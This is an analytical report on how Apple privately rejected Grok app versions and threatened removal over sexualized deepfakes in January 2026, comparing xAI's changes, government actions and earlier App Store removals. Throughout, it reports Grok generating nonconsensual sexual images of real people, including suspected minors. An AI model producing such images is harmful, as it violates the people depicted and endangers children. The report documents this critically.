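Neither Apple nor Google explained itself in public. They did not immediately answer Reuters on 9 January, and they did not respond to Smalley's request for comment. Moren had seen no public statement from Apple or Cook when he wrote his column. On 29 January, six days after the senators' deadline, DiResta and Szóka wrote that the app stores still had not responded.

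Apple answered the senators the next day, in the letter that stayed private until April, more than ten weeks later. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes that letter but none from Google, and no reply from Google is publicly known. Google may have replied privately, as Apple did.

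## What Apple told the senators it had done

Apple answered Wyden, Markey and Luján on 30 January 2026, a week after their deadline. It said it had found both the X and Grok apps in breach of its guidelines and had pressed their developers for changes. It said it had also rejected new versions of Grok until the app was much better, and had warned Grok's developer that it could remove the app. Apple never did remove it, which MacTech regretted in *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

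Nearly everything the public knows about this exchange comes from Apple's letter, and the full letter does not seem to be public. The outlets that quote it at length use the same three sentences (80 words), which cover the later part of the exchange. The only source for the earlier part is NBC News's summary of the letter. Some outlets mixed the summary with the quotations, so a reporter probably wrote a few of the phrases now attributed to Apple.

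### From the first complaints to approval

The steps below follow the fullest account, 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*, which quotes Apple's three sentences as a block and NBC News's article separately.

| Step | Whose account |
|---|---|
| Apple receives complaints and sees news coverage of the images | NBC News's summary |
| Apple contacts the teams behind X and Grok | NBC News's summary |
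| Apple finds that both apps break its guidelines | NBC News's summary |
| Apple requires the developers to draw up a plan for better content moderation | NBC News's summary |
| Apple rejects an update to Grok | NBC News's summary |
| Apple reviews new versions of both apps, is largely satisfied with X and rejects Grok | Apple's own words |
| Apple warns Grok's developer that it could remove the app | Apple's own words |
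| Apple and the developer have further contact, and the developer makes more changes | Apple's own words |
| Apple approves Grok's latest version | Apple's own words |

By this account, Apple contacted the two teams because of complaints and press reports, not its routine checks on approved apps. The complaints may have included the senators' letter of 9 January demanding action, or Apple may have contacted the teams before that letter arrived.

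The outlets differ on whether Apple contacted the developers before or after it found the breaches. Either order is possible, and the difference is minor. The Next Web reports that Apple found the breaches while reviewing versions xAI had submitted, and then contacted the developers. heise's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* mentions the contact first.

Outlets writing about the first rejection most often quote the phrase "didn't go far enough". The Next Web presents it as what Apple told the developer, and MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* also attributes it to Apple. 9to5Mac includes it among the phrases it took from NBC News's article. The wording is probably NBC's, because Apple's three sentences use formal compliance language ("remained out of compliance", "to remedy the violation") without contractions. Apple's reasons for the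 first rejection are therefore unknown, beyond the gist that xAI had changed something and Apple wanted more.

Leeman's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk's Grok From App Store* quotes two other phrases, "takedown warning" and "improved software". Neither appears in Apple's three sentences, and both read like a journalist's shorthand. The first two of Apple's sentences come from its letter to the senators, in which Apple described its messages to xAI. Leeman introduced them as coming from "follow-up messages", as if Apple had sent those sentences to xAI. Nobody has published the actual messages.

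Apple was largely satisfied with the X app but rejected the Grok app, even though both had the same owner and the same servers made their images. Independent evidence from AI Forensics supports that distinction. In mid-January it found far fewer revealing pictures in Grok's public replies on X, while users' direct conversations with Grok were still overwhelmingly sexual. But the X app also had a Grok tab. If a reviewer could get the same pictures there as in the Grok app, it is hard to see why X did better, and no outlet reports whether Apple tested the tab.

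### When Apple made the threat

Press reports disagree about when Apple threatened to remove Grok. MacRumors reports that the warning came with the rejection of xAI's "initial fix". The Next Web's summary says the same and adds that "only a second submission passed", but the article itself describes two rejections. heise reports that Apple began with an ultimatum to both companies.

Apple's own wording suggests that the warning came at a later stage. Apple wrote that it had reviewed "the next submissions made by the developers", which implies that it had already dealt with earlier ones, and that Grok "remained" out of compliance. The next sentence, which contains the warning, begins with "As a result", which ties the warning to the failure of this revised version. NBC News reported that Apple had already rejected an earlier update, so Apple rejected two versions of Grok before approving a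 third.

Three is a minimum, because Apple wrote that it had approved Grok's "latest submission" after "further engagement and changes", and it could have rejected other versions in the meantime. 9to5Mac and MacTech both print an ellipsis between the warning and the approval. The ellipsis may replace sentences Apple wrote, or only a line of NBC News's narration between two quotations.

The number of submissions for X is even less clear. Apple wrote of "submissions" and "developers" in the plural, so X had probably submitted an earlier version too, but no outlet reports that Apple rejected it.

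An early ultimatum like the one heise describes is possible, since even Apple's routine first message to the developer of a problem app implies that the app will be removed if it isn't changed. But only heise reports an explicit ultimatum at that stage, and only heise says it also applied to X. In Apple's own wording, the warning concerns only Grok. heise also writes that X improved quickly while the developer of the Grok app "took its time". Apple was satisfied with X first, but that could equally mean that Grok had more to fix.

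Outlets also differ on how firm the threat was. MacRumors reported that Apple warned Grok "would be removed" without more changes, but Apple wrote "could be removed", which left it free to do nothing if xAI refused. Apple also avoided the word "threat" and wrote that it had "notified the developer". "Threat" is still a fair description, because Apple named a condition and a penalty and had the power to impose it, as it had done when it removed Parler over moderation five years earlier.

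Apple's rejections would have been awkward without that threat, because each one blocked an update that xAI had presumably written to fix the problem and left the version Apple had already judged to be in breach available to anyone.

The senators had wanted Apple to remove the apps first and allow them back once the problems were fixed. Announcing their January letter, Senator Ron Wyden called on Apple to remove both apps immediately until Musk had addressed "these disturbing and likely illegal activities". Apple instead left the Grok app up while it was being fixed. People who wanted Grok for other purposes could therefore still get it, but Apple went on distributing an app that it had itself found in breach.

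### "Substantially resolved" and "substantially improved"

Apple described the outcomes for the two apps differently. X had "substantially resolved its violations", whereas Grok had "substantially improved".

Resolving a violation means ending it, but "substantially" weakens the claim. It suggests that X had dealt with most of the problem, or the most serious part, and allows that some of it remained. The senators could fairly have told Apple that its statement was false if X had gone on producing abusive pictures at anything like the old rate, but not merely because some pictures still appeared.

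"Improved" commits Apple to less, because it compares Grok only with earlier versions of itself. Suppose Grok had been granting nine in ten requests to undress someone, and the approved version granted one in ten. That would be a substantial improvement, but with enough requests Grok would still undress a great many people. In the sentences made public, Apple doesn't describe how Grok performed before or after the changes, so outsiders can hardly test the claim.

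Apple told the senators that the previous version of Grok "remained out of compliance". For the new version, Apple wrote that Grok had substantially improved and that Apple "therefore approved" the submission, which makes improvement the reason for the approval. Apple did not say in its published words that the new version complied with the rules. Leeman did, reporting that Grok had made more changes and "found itself in compliance".

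On a more charitable reading, the approval may itself amount to a finding that Grok complied, because App Review exists to keep out versions that break the rules and the exception that lets bug fixes through does not cover safety. Compliance also does not have to mean blocking every abusive picture, since Rule 1.2 requires a method for filtering objectionable material and no filter catches everything. If Apple was judging Grok under that rule, a much better filter might have been enough, and "substantially improved" would naturally describe it.

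Apple's demand for a content-moderation plan fits rule 1.2 well. But The Next Web describes the breach with the words "offensive, insensitive, upsetting", which come from rule 1.1. That rule covers the content itself, and a single sexual deepfake plainly falls under it. No outlet quotes Apple naming the rule it applied, so the charitable reading is plausible but unproven.

Even on that reading, Apple did not tell the senators that Grok had stopped making sexual deepfakes, at least in the text that is public. Saying so would have been rash, because xAI could change the model on its servers at any time, and NBC News reported in April that Grok was still making such images.

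Apple probably chose the phrase "substantially improved" with care. It was writing to critics in Congress while xAI was suing it, partly over a claim that Apple had dragged out its reviews of Grok. Leeman mentions that claim, and Apple denies it. The phrase let Apple avoid declaring Grok safe, which would have made any later abuse embarrassing, and avoid listing what was still wrong, which would have led the senators to ask why it had approved the app.

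### What is still not public

Apple has not published the date of any step, but it had approved Grok by 30 January. The scandal broke around the turn of the year, so the exchange probably took about four weeks at most. Apple completes most reviews within a day, so most of that time probably went to xAI's changes and the discussions between the companies rather than to the three reviews. Apple may have answered the senators late because it wanted to report a finished matter, though that is a guess. Without the dates, nobody outside the companies can tell how long Apple kept distributing an app that it had found in breach.

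The moderation plan is also private. heise reports that xAI promised Apple restrictions on image editing and stronger access controls. This is the only description of any promises to Apple, and it may just reflect measures that xAI had announced publicly. It is unknown whether xAI promised anything for the period after approval. For example, a promise to tell Apple before loosening the model would have covered the weakness that App Review could not.

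Apple also has not explained how it tested Grok. The results would depend heavily on how many requests its reviewers tried, what kinds of photos they used, and whether they tested videos and the paid features. Testing for sexual images of children is especially problematic because a reviewer who succeeded would have made material that is illegal in most countries. Apple may have relied partly on xAI's own account of its safeguards.

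The standard Grok had to meet is also unclear. Apple rejected one revised version and approved a later one, but the public doesn't know what difference Apple saw between them. A developer of a similar image app could learn little more from the episode than that Apple wants "substantial" improvement. The published part of the warning includes no deadline. Apple may have given xAI one privately, and a threat to act within days would have been much stronger than an open-ended one.

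Nothing public shows whether Apple considered Grok one of the extreme cases that its guidelines commit it to reporting to the authorities.

The full letter might answer some of these questions. heise writes that NBC News "published" it, but the other outlets write that NBC News obtained it. The outlets that quote Apple at length print the same sentences, and 9to5Mac and MacTech omit text at the same place, so they most likely copied from NBC News's article and had not seen the whole letter.

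The letter also gives only Apple's side. The senators suspected Apple of doing nothing, so it had a motive to make its dealings with xAI look firm. But Apple would have been foolish to invent a rejection or a warning, because the senators could have asked xAI for its version, and xAI was already Apple's opponent in court and could have disproved the claim by checking its own messages. The main steps are probably accurate, but how hard Apple pushed is less certain.

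### Comments since the letter became public

xAI has neither confirmed nor disputed Apple's account in any statement that the press has reported. After NBC News's report in April, X posted that it and xAI "strictly prohibit" users from making explicit deepfakes without consent or undressing real people. MacRumors printed the statement, which lists safeguards including "continuous monitoring of public usage", "frequent model updates" and "prompt filters". It does not mention Apple, the rejections or the warning. Most of the safeguards presumably operate on xAI's servers. If measures like these were behind the improvement in January, then Apple approved the Grok app largely because of things that were not in the version it had received.

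On 18 November 2026, the senators wrote to Apple, Google and Meta about nudify apps. Senator Ron Wyden's office, in *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), said the senators had raised concerns nearly a year earlier about X and Grok "remaining available". The office published the new letters but neither published nor mentioned Apple's January reply. The senators questioned whether Apple and Google could "monitor apps after approval". Apple's published sentences do not address that part of the Grok case.

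Apple responded by telling The Guardian that it prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after passing review, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026). As MacDailyNews summarizes the response, Apple did not mention Grok. The app was still in the App Store on 3 December, according to Sherman's *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). The senators have given Apple until 9 December to explain how it vets AI image tools.

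## What xAI changed in January 2026 and how far Apple caused it

When Apple's letter became public in April, MacRumors wrote that Apple "was in fact the instigator of the changes" xAI had made to Grok in January. If that is right, Apple prompted restrictions that reporters at the time linked to public outrage and government pressure. xAI made two main rounds of changes in January and another in March. Each round covered only some of the places where people used Grok, so Apple may have influenced some rounds more than others.

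| Where people used Grok | After 9 January | After 14 January | After mid-March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies on X | Images for subscribers only | No edits putting real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers | No new limit reported |
| "Edit image" button on X | Open to everyone | Unclear | Unclear |
| Grok tab in X | Open to everyone | Still undressed a man in a later test | Unclear |
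| Grok app and website | Free to everyone | Still made nudes of real people on 15 January | Subscribers only |

### Image replies for subscribers only

Between Thursday 8 and Friday 9 January, Grok's account on X stopped making images in public replies for non-paying users. These users instead received a reply saying that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", with a link to subscribe. On Friday, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the limit followed widespread condemnation.

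Grok's message made the limit sound broader than it was. According to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, it seemed to apply only when someone tagged Grok in a post. Any user could still alter a picture with X's "edit image" button, and the Grok app and website still made images and videos for free. The Verge found simple workarounds, according to Tech Brew (2026), and Wired reported that the website was still producing extremely graphic material for free. Subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in pictures in public replies. The limit reduced the number of people who could do this, but xAI had announced no change in what Grok would generate.

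### Revealing clothing and blocks by country

xAI announced such a change on 14 January. X's safety account said it had taken "technological measures" to stop Grok's account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. TechSpot (2026) reported that this applied to subscribers as well, and that only subscribers could use the account to make or edit other images.

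X and xAI also promised to "geoblock" images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, which means blocking them only where they are illegal. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the ban on altering photos applied worldwide, while the ban on generating such pictures depended on local law.

In the UK, sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already a crime, but creating or requesting one became a crime only on 6 February. So for another three weeks, the promise, read literally, did not require xAI to stop British users from privately making such images of adults.

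Within a day, on 15 January, Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge reported that the Grok app and website were still making photorealistic nudes of real people, including in the UK, according to Harrison Dupré. A reporter at The Verge later tested Grok on photos of himself. It put him in bikinis and fetish gear for free in the Grok app, on the website and in the chat interface on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website did not require an account. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people it suspected were minors.

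Grok's public replies on X did improve, apparently before the announcement. The share of revealing images had already dropped sharply in the sample that AI Forensics took on 13 and 14 January. The subscriber limit could explain a fall in the number of images, but it would have cut the revealing share only if free users asked for such images much more often than subscribers did. More likely, xAI tightened Grok on X some days before announcing it.

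### The March paywall

Around 19 March, free users lost access to Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, in the Grok app and on the website. Users quoted by CTech complained that free six-second videos had disappeared with "zero notice". According to a post reproduced in LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026), xAI gave user growth as the reason, and an employee said the tool would be paid-only "in the near term". Musk had earlier said it would be free only for a limited time.

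The March change closed the free route that CNN had pointed out in January, so it may have prevented some abuse, but subscribers could still use the tool. xAI did not present the change as a safety measure, and it came seven weeks after Apple told the senators that Grok was approved.

### Pressure from governments

Several authorities had made demands of X before the first limit. On 2 January India's IT ministry gave it 72 hours to report what it was doing about obscene content, and French prosecutors promised to investigate. The British media regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok through 2026. X answered Ofcom in time, and the limit on replies took effect on 9 January.

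Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later, making them the first countries to block it (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). Malaysia had already warned X and was dissatisfied with safeguards that mostly relied on users reporting images afterwards, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Malaysia's regulator also appointed lawyers to begin legal proceedings. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, and its telecoms regulator blocked Grok nationwide within 24 hours of the government's request (Manila Bulletin, 2026).

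All three governments relented in exchange for promises:

- **The Philippines** announced on 21 January that it would restore access. Its cybercrime agency said Grok's developer had told it that the platform would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Manila Bulletin reported that xAI had also pledged to exclude pornography entirely.
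- **Malaysia** lifted its block on 23 January, two days after officials met representatives of X. The company confirmed that it had put the required measures in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The regulator did not specify what they were, as The Sun Malaysia noted.
- **Indonesia** began restoring access on 1 February. X Corp had written to the minister promising stronger technical safeguards, restricted access to some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for handling incidents. ANTARA quoted an Indonesian official, Alexander Sabar, who called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and threatened a new ban if X broke its word.

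xAI pledged much more to the Philippines than it announced publicly. It may have kept that pledge in the Philippines, but it did not remove image editing everywhere. Like Apple, the three governments ended up relying on xAI's commitments about a model it could change at any time. But they cut off access to Grok before negotiating, while Apple only threatened to remove it from the App Store.

Regulators in larger markets acted more slowly but could impose bigger penalties. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to block a site. On 14 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported the investigation at 5:50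 pm UTC, hours before X announced its ban on revealing edits. A report carried by PBS described the investigation as part of the pushback that preceded X's announcement. xAI could hardly have developed and deployed the ban in those few hours, but the investigation may have affected when X announced it.

Other official steps came too late to have caused either January change. Two days after opening his investigation, Bonta ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing sexual deepfakes and CSAM and to report its progress within five days. He objected that xAI had used Grok's "spicy mode" as a selling point, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own investigation to find out whether X had assessed the risks before building Grok into the network, according to its *Commission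 investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

On 23 January a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general, from 31 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, also wrote to xAI. They acknowledged that its recent measures seemed to have reduced the number of sexualized images, according to the North Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). But they wanted xAI to explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing such images, delete the existing ones and act against the users responsible. They also wanted X users to control whether Grok could edit their posts. This would have let users keep the image editor Musk announced in December from altering their posts, regardless of what images Grok could produce.

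### The case for Apple

MacRumors made the strongest claim for Apple's influence. The Next Web wrote that Apple's letter "explains" the seemingly inconsistent changes of January, including the subscriber limit and the blocks by country, while 9to5Mac wrote more cautiously that the details "help explain" them. All three relied on NBC News's account of the letter, and none dated any of Apple's dealings with xAI.

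There is good evidence that Apple caused at least some of xAI's changes. Apple refused to publish new versions of the Grok app, said removal would be the next step, and approved a version only after the developer had made further changes. This account comes from Apple, but xAI has not disputed it. xAI is unlikely to have made those changes for wholly unrelated reasons when it was threatened with losing access to new iPhone users.

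Apple could also act where some regulators could not. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. If the images are pornographic, the Act does apply, but it requires only age checks. The European Commission's investigation was about Grok's role in X. Apple's rules applied to the Grok app, a source of Grok's most explicit images, whether or not users shared what they made.

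xAI's piecemeal changes that month also fit Apple's account. xAI may have made a small change, learned that it was not enough and then made a larger one. But it could have made much the same series of changes while trying to satisfy one government after another.

### The case against

Apple's role in the first limit is doubtful. If Apple contacted xAI only after the senators' letter of 9 January, it was too late to influence the limit, which X had introduced the night before. If Apple wrote in the first week of January, it could have contributed, but India, Ofcom and the European Commission were making demands at the same time. A paywall would also be a strange response to Apple, whose content rules make no exception for paying customers.

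Blocking by country fits Apple's rules even less well. Rule 1.1, Apple's ban on offensive and upsetting content, applies whether or not a picture is legal where someone makes it. Apple also requires apps to obey local law, so the geoblock would have helped xAI somewhat, but Grok could still have made the same pictures everywhere else. The block looks much more like a response to governments, and X described it in terms of what local law forbids.

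The worldwide ban on revealing edits is the change Apple is most likely to have wanted. But X announced it for Grok's account on the social network, and reporters were still getting nudes from the Grok app the next day. Apple was more dissatisfied with the app than with X, so if Apple had been the main force behind the announcement, it would probably have focused on the app.

Apple's warning probably came around 14 January or later, after xAI had made the changes on X that MacRumors credited to Apple. According to Apple's letter, the review that led to the warning found that X had largely solved its problem and Grok had not. That fits the middle of January, when Grok's public replies on X had become much tamer but the Grok app had not. In the first week of the month, X was still full of sexual deepfakes.

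This dating is only an inference. Apple's reviewers may have seen an improved version of X before the public did, and Apple had contacted both teams and rejected an earlier Grok update before it gave the warning. That first contact could have helped cause the cleanup on X even if the threat did not. Still, calling Apple the "instigator" implies that it started the process, and nothing published shows that it acted before the governments did. 9to5Mac's "help explain" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. Apple probably had the most influence on the Grok app in the second half of January, but the public knows least about xAI's changes to the app in that period.

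### Evidence that would decide it

The date of Apple's first message to xAI matters most, because if Apple wrote after 8 January, it did not cause the subscriber limit. The dates of the two known rejections would show whether xAI tightened Grok on X in response to Apple or had already tightened it by the time Apple looked again. Outsiders may be able to narrow down some of these dates, because the App Store lists the release dates of an app's recent versions. A gap in Grok's updates in January would suggest when Apple was holding them back, though it would not show when the two companies first spoke.

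The moderation plan that Apple demanded would also be strong evidence. If the plan proposed the ban on revealing edits before xAI announced it, there is a good case that Apple helped shape the ban. If the plan only listed measures that were already public, the case is weak. The plan could also be compared with X's answers to Ofcom. X first replied by 9 January, and Ofcom sent it legally binding requests for information in the week after opening its investigation. If X promised Ofcom the same measures before promising them to Apple, Apple was asking for something xAI had already agreed to.

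xAI's records of changes to its servers would show when Grok actually became stricter, and whether the app, the website and X changed together. A change that reached only the iPhone app would point to Apple. A change that reached all of them at once could have had any of several causes, because xAI may have found it easier to fix the shared model than to fix one app. In that case only xAI's internal messages from January could show whether it would have done the same without Apple.

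## The April 2026 disclosure and the dispute over acting in private

On 14 April 2026, NBC News reported that it had obtained Apple's letter to the three senators. Neither Apple nor the senators had previously shared the letter, according to iDrop News. MacRumors wrote that the senators' January letter had apparently prompted the disclosure. That letter explains why Apple wrote its reply, but not how NBC News obtained the reply ten weeks later.

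The same day, as 9to5Mac noted, NBC News published a second report that found Grok was still making sexualized images of people without their consent, even after Apple's threat. X responded with a general statement about its safeguards. Apple and the senators seem not to have commented publicly on the report.

Most commentators were unimpressed with Apple's response. In *Apple Threatened to Remove Grok AI App*, Hart of The Verge pointed out that Apple had kept its threat private while people publicly criticized its handling of the crisis. iDrop News conceded that Apple "didn't turn an entirely blind eye" to Grok but thought it should have done more. AppleInsider wrote that Apple had made "a conscious choice" to let the X and Grok apps keep operating. MacDailyNews' *Apple threatened to remove xAI’s Grok from its App Store* (2026) was the main exception and approved of how Apple had handled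 the matter. The site's writers say they use Grok every day and recommend it.

### Why Apple did not carry out the threat

iDrop News asked in a headline why Tim Cook had not removed Grok from the App Store. According to Apple's letter, xAI made more changes and Apple approved the app, so Apple had no reason to go further.

That answer depends on how well the changes worked, and it does not explain why Apple left the app in the store while xAI made them. AppleInsider attributed the decision to Musk's power, writing that Apple would have thrown out any other developer "without question" and that Musk had money and influence in government. xAI was already suing Apple under antitrust law, which may also have made Apple more cautious.

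A commenter on MacRumors' report made the more specific accusation that Apple would have pulled a small developer's app first and asked for the fix afterwards, and quoted Tim Cook's assurance that Apple's rules "apply evenly to everyone". heise reported that critics held a similar view and mentioned that Apple had recently blocked updates to "vibe coding" apps, which let people build software by describing it to an AI. But Apple blocked Grok's updates too, so that example doesn't show that it treated Grok differently. Cases in which Apple removed an app or threatened to are a better test.

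### Earlier removals and threats

| App | Date | Ground | Warning from Apple | What Apple did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumblr | November 2018 | Child abuse images that got past its filters | None reported | Removed it | Back within four weeks, after Tumblr announced a ban on adult content |
| Facebook and Instagram | 2019 | Trade in domestic workers | Yes | Threatened removal | Both stayed, and the trade continued |
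| Parler | January 2021 | Posts encouraging violence | Yes, with 24 hours to respond | Removed it | Apple agreed to its return in April 2021 |
| Twitter | November 2022 | None given | Musk alleged a threat, then withdrew the claim | Nothing | Stayed |
| Three image-making apps | April 2024 | Ads offering nudes of people without consent | None reported | Removed them | No return reported |
| ICEBlock | October 2025 | Location data that people could use to harm officers | None reported | Removed it | The developer sued federal officials |
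| Grok | January 2026 | Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Rejected at least two versions and threatened removal | Stayed, after Apple approved a later version |

Tumblr, a blogging network then owned by Yahoo, disappeared from the App Store on 16 November 2018. According to MacRumors (2018), it said only that it was "working to resolve an issue" until the technology site CNET asked about images of child abuse. Tumblr then explained that a routine audit had found images not yet in the industry database it used to screen uploads. 9to5Mac reported that Apple had earlier removed the messaging app Telegram for similar reasons. The BBC's *Tumblr returns to App Store after porn ban* (2018) reported that Apple let Tumblr back in December, after it had promised to ban adult content.

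The three image-making apps produced the images most like Grok's. 404 Media found in April 2024 that they were advertising that they could make nude pictures of people without consent. Apple did not answer the site's first request for comment. It asked for more information after the story was published and confirmed a day later that it had removed the apps, according to iMore's *Apple yanks multiple AI nude-generating apps from the iPhone's App Store*. 404 Media had to supply links to the apps and concluded that Apple had not been able to find them itself.

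ICEBlock let people mark on a map where they had seen US immigration agents in public. The app was in the App Store by April 2025, and more than a million people had signed up by 2 October. That day Attorney General Pam Bondi's office demanded that Apple remove it, and Apple soon complied, according to Fortune (2025). The developer, Joshua Aaron, heard about it "out of the blue", according to the *Amended Complaint* (2026) that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed on his behalf with a law firm. Apple's email to Aaron, which The National (2025) saw, cited "information provided to Apple by law enforcement" and said the app broke rule 1.1.1, which bans content likely to harm a targeted individual or group.

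Apple did warn Parler before removing it. It gave Parler 24 hours to produce a plan for moderating posts and removed it a day later, in the week of the riot at the US Capitol, as Gurman (2021) reported in *Apple boots conservative social site Parler from App Store*. In a later letter to two Republican legislators, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Ken Buck, Apple (2021) wrote that it had already warned Parler several times about similar failures. It also wrote that it considered Parler's new plan insufficient, and that the App Review team and two senior review boards decided on removal. Parler applied to return early in 2021 and Apple turned it down (Fortune, 2021), but on 14 April Apple told it that an updated version would pass.

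Apple's threat to Facebook stayed secret for two years. In 2019 the BBC's Arabic service reported that people in the Middle East were using Facebook and Instagram to buy and sell domestic workers, most of them women from Africa and Asia. Apple then threatened to remove both apps, according to *Apple threatened to ban Facebook over concerns it facilitated buying, trading maids* (2021), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Facebook publicly promised to crack down, and Apple relented. The threat became public only because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents. They show that Facebook had known about the trade before the BBC report and admitted that it was "under-enforcing on confirmed abusive activity". In October 2021 a quick search for "maids" in Arabic still brought up accounts listing women's ages and prices.

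Musk's complaint about Twitter probably shouldn't be counted among Apple's threats. On 28 November 2022 he accused Apple of threatening to block Twitter from the App Store without saying why. Apple did not respond publicly, according to TechCentral (2022). Fortune (2022) reported that two days later, after meeting Cook, Musk called it a "misunderstanding" and wrote that Apple "never considered doing so". Musk was willing to publicize a threat from Apple that apparently did not exist, yet in January 2026 he seems to have kept quiet about a real one, perhaps because complaining would have revealed that Apple had found Grok in breach of its rules.

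### Did Grok get special treatment?

Apple was following its usual practice when it warned xAI first. It told Lee and Buck that it normally notifies developers of a problem and lets them submit a corrected version, or gives them time to comply. In 2020 it rejected about 30,000 apps under the rules on objectionable and user-generated content, and it eventually approved most of them. But those figures don't separate new apps from published ones, so they don't show how often Apple leaves a published app in the store while it is causing serious harm. The difference matters because nobody can download a rejected new app until the developer has fixed it, while Grok was already on a great many phones.

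Apple asked both Parler and xAI for a moderation plan, but only xAI got a second chance after its first response fell short. Apple removed Parler about a day after asking because the plan was too weak, whereas it rejected at least two versions of Grok and kept the app in the store throughout. Apple did have grounds for less patience with Parler, which had been warned before and had at times said it did not want to moderate content at all. Some posts on Parler called for violence against specific people, days after a deadly riot, and xAI was at least submitting changes.

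Tumblr is the hardest case for Apple to reconcile with its treatment of Grok, because Tumblr's users had uploaded the illegal images and its filters had missed them, while Grok made its images itself. Apple told Lee and Buck that it works closely with law enforcement on child exploitation and that its contact with developers may vary accordingly, which could explain why Tumblr disappeared so abruptly. But Apple might then have been expected to act just as fast against Grok after 8 January, when the Internet Watch Foundation reported finding sexualized images of girls aged 11 to 13. Apple may have treated the two differently because Tumblr had confirmed that the images were on its own service, whereas the foundation found its images on a dark web forum and could say only that Grok had apparently made them.

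Tumblr also counts against the idea that Apple removes only small developers' apps, because its owner, Yahoo, was then part of the telecoms company Verizon. The three image-making apps fit that idea better, but Apple had another reason to treat them differently from X and Grok. They advertised the abuse itself, while most people used X and Grok for other things.

In April, critics mostly compared Grok with ICEBlock. iDrop News argued that the harm ICEBlock might have caused could hardly be worse than what Grok was doing, and it is right about the harm. ICEBlock did not let users post photos or videos. Apple cited the danger that someone might misuse a location, whereas Grok had already harmed people, including children.

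ICEBlock's removal is weaker evidence of how Apple applies its rules without government pressure. On 17 April, three days after NBC News's report, federal judge Jorge Alonso in Illinois ruled on Eyes Up, a similar app that Apple had also removed. He found that the app's maker and the creator of a Facebook group were likely to prove that officials had illegally coerced Apple and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Trump Admin In Battle Over ICE Monitoring Tools*. Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms To Censor* (2026) noted that the removals coincided with ICEBlock's. In Aaron's case, the government argues that he has not separated officials' criticism of ICEBlock from Apple's independent reasons for acting, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

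Apple also objected to the purpose of ICEBlock itself, so Aaron could not have satisfied it with a better filter. But a warning would have given him a chance to argue, and Apple had approved that same purpose only months earlier. The contrast with Grok is better evidence of whose demands Apple obeys than of its view of Musk. Apple removed ICEBlock the same day the attorney general demanded it, but took three weeks to send a letter to three senators in the minority.

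The Facebook case resembles Grok's most closely. In both, Apple acted after press reports about a very large company, threatened it in private, accepted its promises or changes, and left its apps in the store. Abuse continued each time, and the public learned of the threat only when someone disclosed documents. Apple might have feared Musk, but it had no obvious reason to fear Facebook's owner in the same way, so the precedent weakens the theory that Musk's politics protected Grok. It supports the broader complaint, which heise mentioned, that Apple goes easy on companies with money and reach.

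Even that complaint rests on a handful of public cases. When Apple privately warns a small developer and the developer complies, the warning usually goes unreported. Apple doesn't disclose how many published apps it has found in serious breach or how long it left each one up, figures that would settle the matter. Judging by the known cases, Apple was more patient with Grok than it usually is with apps that sexualize children, but no more patient than usual with an app of Grok's size.

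### What a private threat can achieve

MacDailyNews made the fullest case for what Apple did. It argued that Apple got its changes without removing the app, which suggests that "negotiation and iterative fixes can often be more effective than outright bans". A developer whose app is still in the store has customers to lose and a reason to keep its engineers working on the problem. Removal can backfire, as it did with Parler, which cut its last three iPhone developers in March 2021 while its app was still barred from the App Store. Parler would have needed those developers to build an acceptable version.

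Social Media Today (2026) said removal could have ruined X's prospects, and speculated that Musk "must have got the call from Apple" in mid-January and then changed course. The article overstates the threat, since Apple's published warning was about the Grok app, not X, and it gives no evidence for the date. But it is right that a warning can work only if the developer has a lot to lose.

Removal also gives a developer a reason to change, because it wants to return to the store. After Apple removed them, Tumblr banned nearly all adult content, and Parler, which had resisted moderation, changed its practices. Apple readmitted Tumblr before the ban took effect, so a developer that promised enough could return quickly. xAI was far richer than Parler and could have kept its engineers through a few weeks outside the store. If MacDailyNews means that removal would have achieved less, its argument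 is therefore weak.

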